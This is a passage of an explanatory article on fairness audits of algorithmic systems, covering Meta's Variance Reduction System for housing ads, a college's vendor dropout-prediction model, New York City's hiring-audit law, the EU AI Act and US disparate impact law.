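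The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender. Meta tells advertisers where people saw an ad but not their race. For the tests on race, the researchers therefore targeted only Black voters in some parts of the state and only white voters in others, so that location revealed race. The two ads in each pair went to separate audiences so that they would not compete with each other. With six ads, two attributes and three repetitions, there were 36 pairs.

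VRS met the settlement's requirements. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less to correct.

But VRS also reduced the number of people who saw the ads by 9.8% on average, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. Without VRS, Meta showed the hair product ad mainly to Black users and women. In four of that ad's six pairs, turning VRS on reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared, a clear case of levelling down.

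The results for variance are less direct than those for reach and cost, because outsiders can't see the eligible shares. Imana and colleagues estimated these shares from the average delivery of the ads with VRS. This assumes that VRS works and could make VRS look more accurate than it is. But the estimates closely matched the make-up of the accounts that Meta had found for the audience lists, which makes a large error less likely. Small one-day campaigns may also respond differently from large ones.

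Meta later extended VRS to employment and credit ads, although the settlement did not require this. When the researchers declared the hair ad as a credit or employment ad, 55% to 60% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 60% to 65% without VRS and 43% to 44% when they declared it as a housing ad. The voluntary version seems much weaker, though this test used only one ad.

### What the settlement allows

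The settlement permits levelling down because it does not require the total number of impressions to stay the same. It also counts impressions instead of people. Suppose men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance would be zero.

The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could matter using about 33,000 political ads, for which Meta publishes data. The target for race lets 19% of ads exceed the limit. A random 19% of the political ads would account for about 19% of impressions, but the largest 19% account for 79%. This calculation shows what the terms allow and isn't evidence that Meta exempts large advertisers.

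The loss of reach was avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers divided a $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each. Together, the four campaigns nearly always reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men than a single $20 campaign using VRS, at a lower cost per person.

Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, however. Imana and colleagues present the method as evidence that something better than VRS is possible, not as a finished solution. Most advertisers could not use it, because they don't know people's race and Meta bars them from targeting housing ads by gender. Meta would have to infer each person's group and split the budget on the advertisers' behalf.

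Meta presents VRS as a way to make the audience that sees an ad more like the audience the advertiser chose. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, writes that the company could not wait for agreement on what fairness in advertising means. Austin also points out that an outside reviewer confirmed twice in 2023 that VRS met the agreed targets. Timmaraju and colleagues defend using the eligible audience as the baseline, arguing that it doesn't depend on Meta's ranking algorithms and still reflects what advertisers want.

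The audit and the reviewer both found that VRS reduces variance, but there is disagreement about whether variance is the right target. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that a fair system should equalize the number of people reached, cover both large and small campaigns, and rule out levelling down. VRS also does not account for disability, national origin, or combinations such as race and gender.

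### Passing an audit without being fair

An operator can pass an audit without being fair if it controls what the auditor sees. Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, the reviewer under the Meta settlement, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta gives Guidehouse the number of impressions by group for each housing ad, with random noise added for privacy. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and checks it against the targets. It can catch arithmetic mistakes but has little means of checking the counts themselves, and it receives no data on costs.

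Accurate figures can still mislead if the operator chooses how to combine them, because overall figures can hide a disparity in some positions, as they did at pymetrics. The auditor, not the operator, should therefore choose the groups, the period and the level of detail.

An operator could also leave out unfavourable records. An auditor can check for this by asking affected people for their own copies of decisions. Suppose an operator has removed 5% of its rejections from the records. If 60 rejected people, chosen at random, show the auditor their letters, the chance that at least one of their rejections is missing from the records is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%. The operator must hand over the records before it learns who the 60 people are.

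Finally, an operator that can recognise an auditor's cases could send them to a fairer model than the one it uses for everyone else. Auditors can make this harder by testing through ordinary accounts, as Imana and colleagues did. An auditor with inside access can also run the model on past cases and check whether it reproduces the decisions people received.

### When a college cannot change its vendor's model

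An organisation that buys a model is also partly an outsider, because it sees the scores and has its own records but often cannot inspect or retrain the model. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a public college in Ontario, Canada, which uses a commercial platform to predict which new students will not complete their programmes. Advisers offer support to the students the model flags.

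The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they trained a replica on the college's records. They then treated the replica as if they could not alter it and applied six corrections to its outputs. The table shows the results for 42,138 students who were not in the training data. "Missed" is the share of students who did not complete their programme and whom the model failed to flag.

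| Correction | Domestic flagged | International flagged | Domestic missed | International missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| New cut-off, the same for everyone | 20.6% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| Scores recalculated for each group | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option classification | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Flipping predictions with a high "bias score" | 24.4% | 8.8% | 43.8% | 55.1% |
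| Replacing predictions that seem to depend on group | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Cut-offs chosen to flag half of each group | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

Two corrections widened the gap in flag rates, from 16 points to 21 with reject option classification and to 20 with replaced predictions. Both require specifying which group is disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions used the smallest group. This widened the gap because the model already predicted success more often for international students, the smaller group. When the researchers instead identified the disadvantaged group from the observed gap, reject option classification narrowed the gap.

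The last correction almost closed the gap, but the college's advisers can handle only about 8% to 25% of students. The correction also flagged 37% of the domestic students and 50% of the international students who went on to complete their programmes.

The gap between groups could also shrink while the model missed more struggling students. When the researchers applied the "bias score" method to gender, the difference in predicted success between women and men fell from 10.8 points to 4.9. But the share of struggling students whom the model missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the figures on a college's dashboard improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

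The exact rates would differ in the vendor's own model, and the corrections were made after training. The comparison still isolates the effect of the corrections, because the students and scores were the same each time. A college can run this check on its own records before it adopts a correction, but it needs the vendor's help to learn why the model favours one group. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies use their contracts to require access to documentation, change logs and independent testing.

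### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit each year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* summarises the city's rules, which specify how to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity.

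Such an audit reveals a gap over one period, but not whether the tool amplified it. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only disparate impact, or unequal results whatever the employer's intention. Nothing requires a comparison with the earlier hiring process or a baseline model. If an employer's impact ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.82 over two audits, the tool might have changed or different people might have applied, and readers could not tell which from the published figures.

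Coverage is also patchy. A tool falls under the law only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important one, or a reason to override other conclusions. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, companies judge for themselves whether this applies to them. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

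In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city agency in charge had found one potential violation among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

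### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem of missing group data. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, process data on ethnic origin, religion, health and other sensitive characteristics when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

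Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on a system's performance after they sell it. Repeated measurements could show that a gap is growing, which a single audit cannot. But the Act does not require a baseline model, so a provider could follow both articles and still not know whether its fairness intervention caused the gap to grow.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In August 2026, Ragnedda and Ruiu reported a political agreement to postpone them while officials complete standards and guidance. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed final deadlines of December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

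### Disparate impact in US law

US federal agencies are pulling back from enforcing disparate impact law. An executive order of April 2025 told them to give such cases low priority, and the employment agency has moved towards withdrawing the guidelines that contain the 0.8 test. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Some states have also added their own rules. For example, an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally.

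To start a disparate impact case, a worker needs evidence that an employer's practice caused a gap, but doesn't have to show amplification. If the employer then shows that the practice is necessary for the business, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the same purpose with less disparity. This can require comparing two models on the same applicants, and the same kind of comparison shows whether an intervention widened a gap.

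Meta faces a similar claim under local law in Washington, DC. The Equal Rights Center (2025), a civil rights group, accuses the company of showing for-profit college ads disproportionately to Black users. In July 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case but did not decide whether the accusation is true. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, argues that such local and state laws matter more as federal enforcement declines. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs could ask for records that outside auditors never see, including any tests Meta ran to compare versions of its delivery algorithm.
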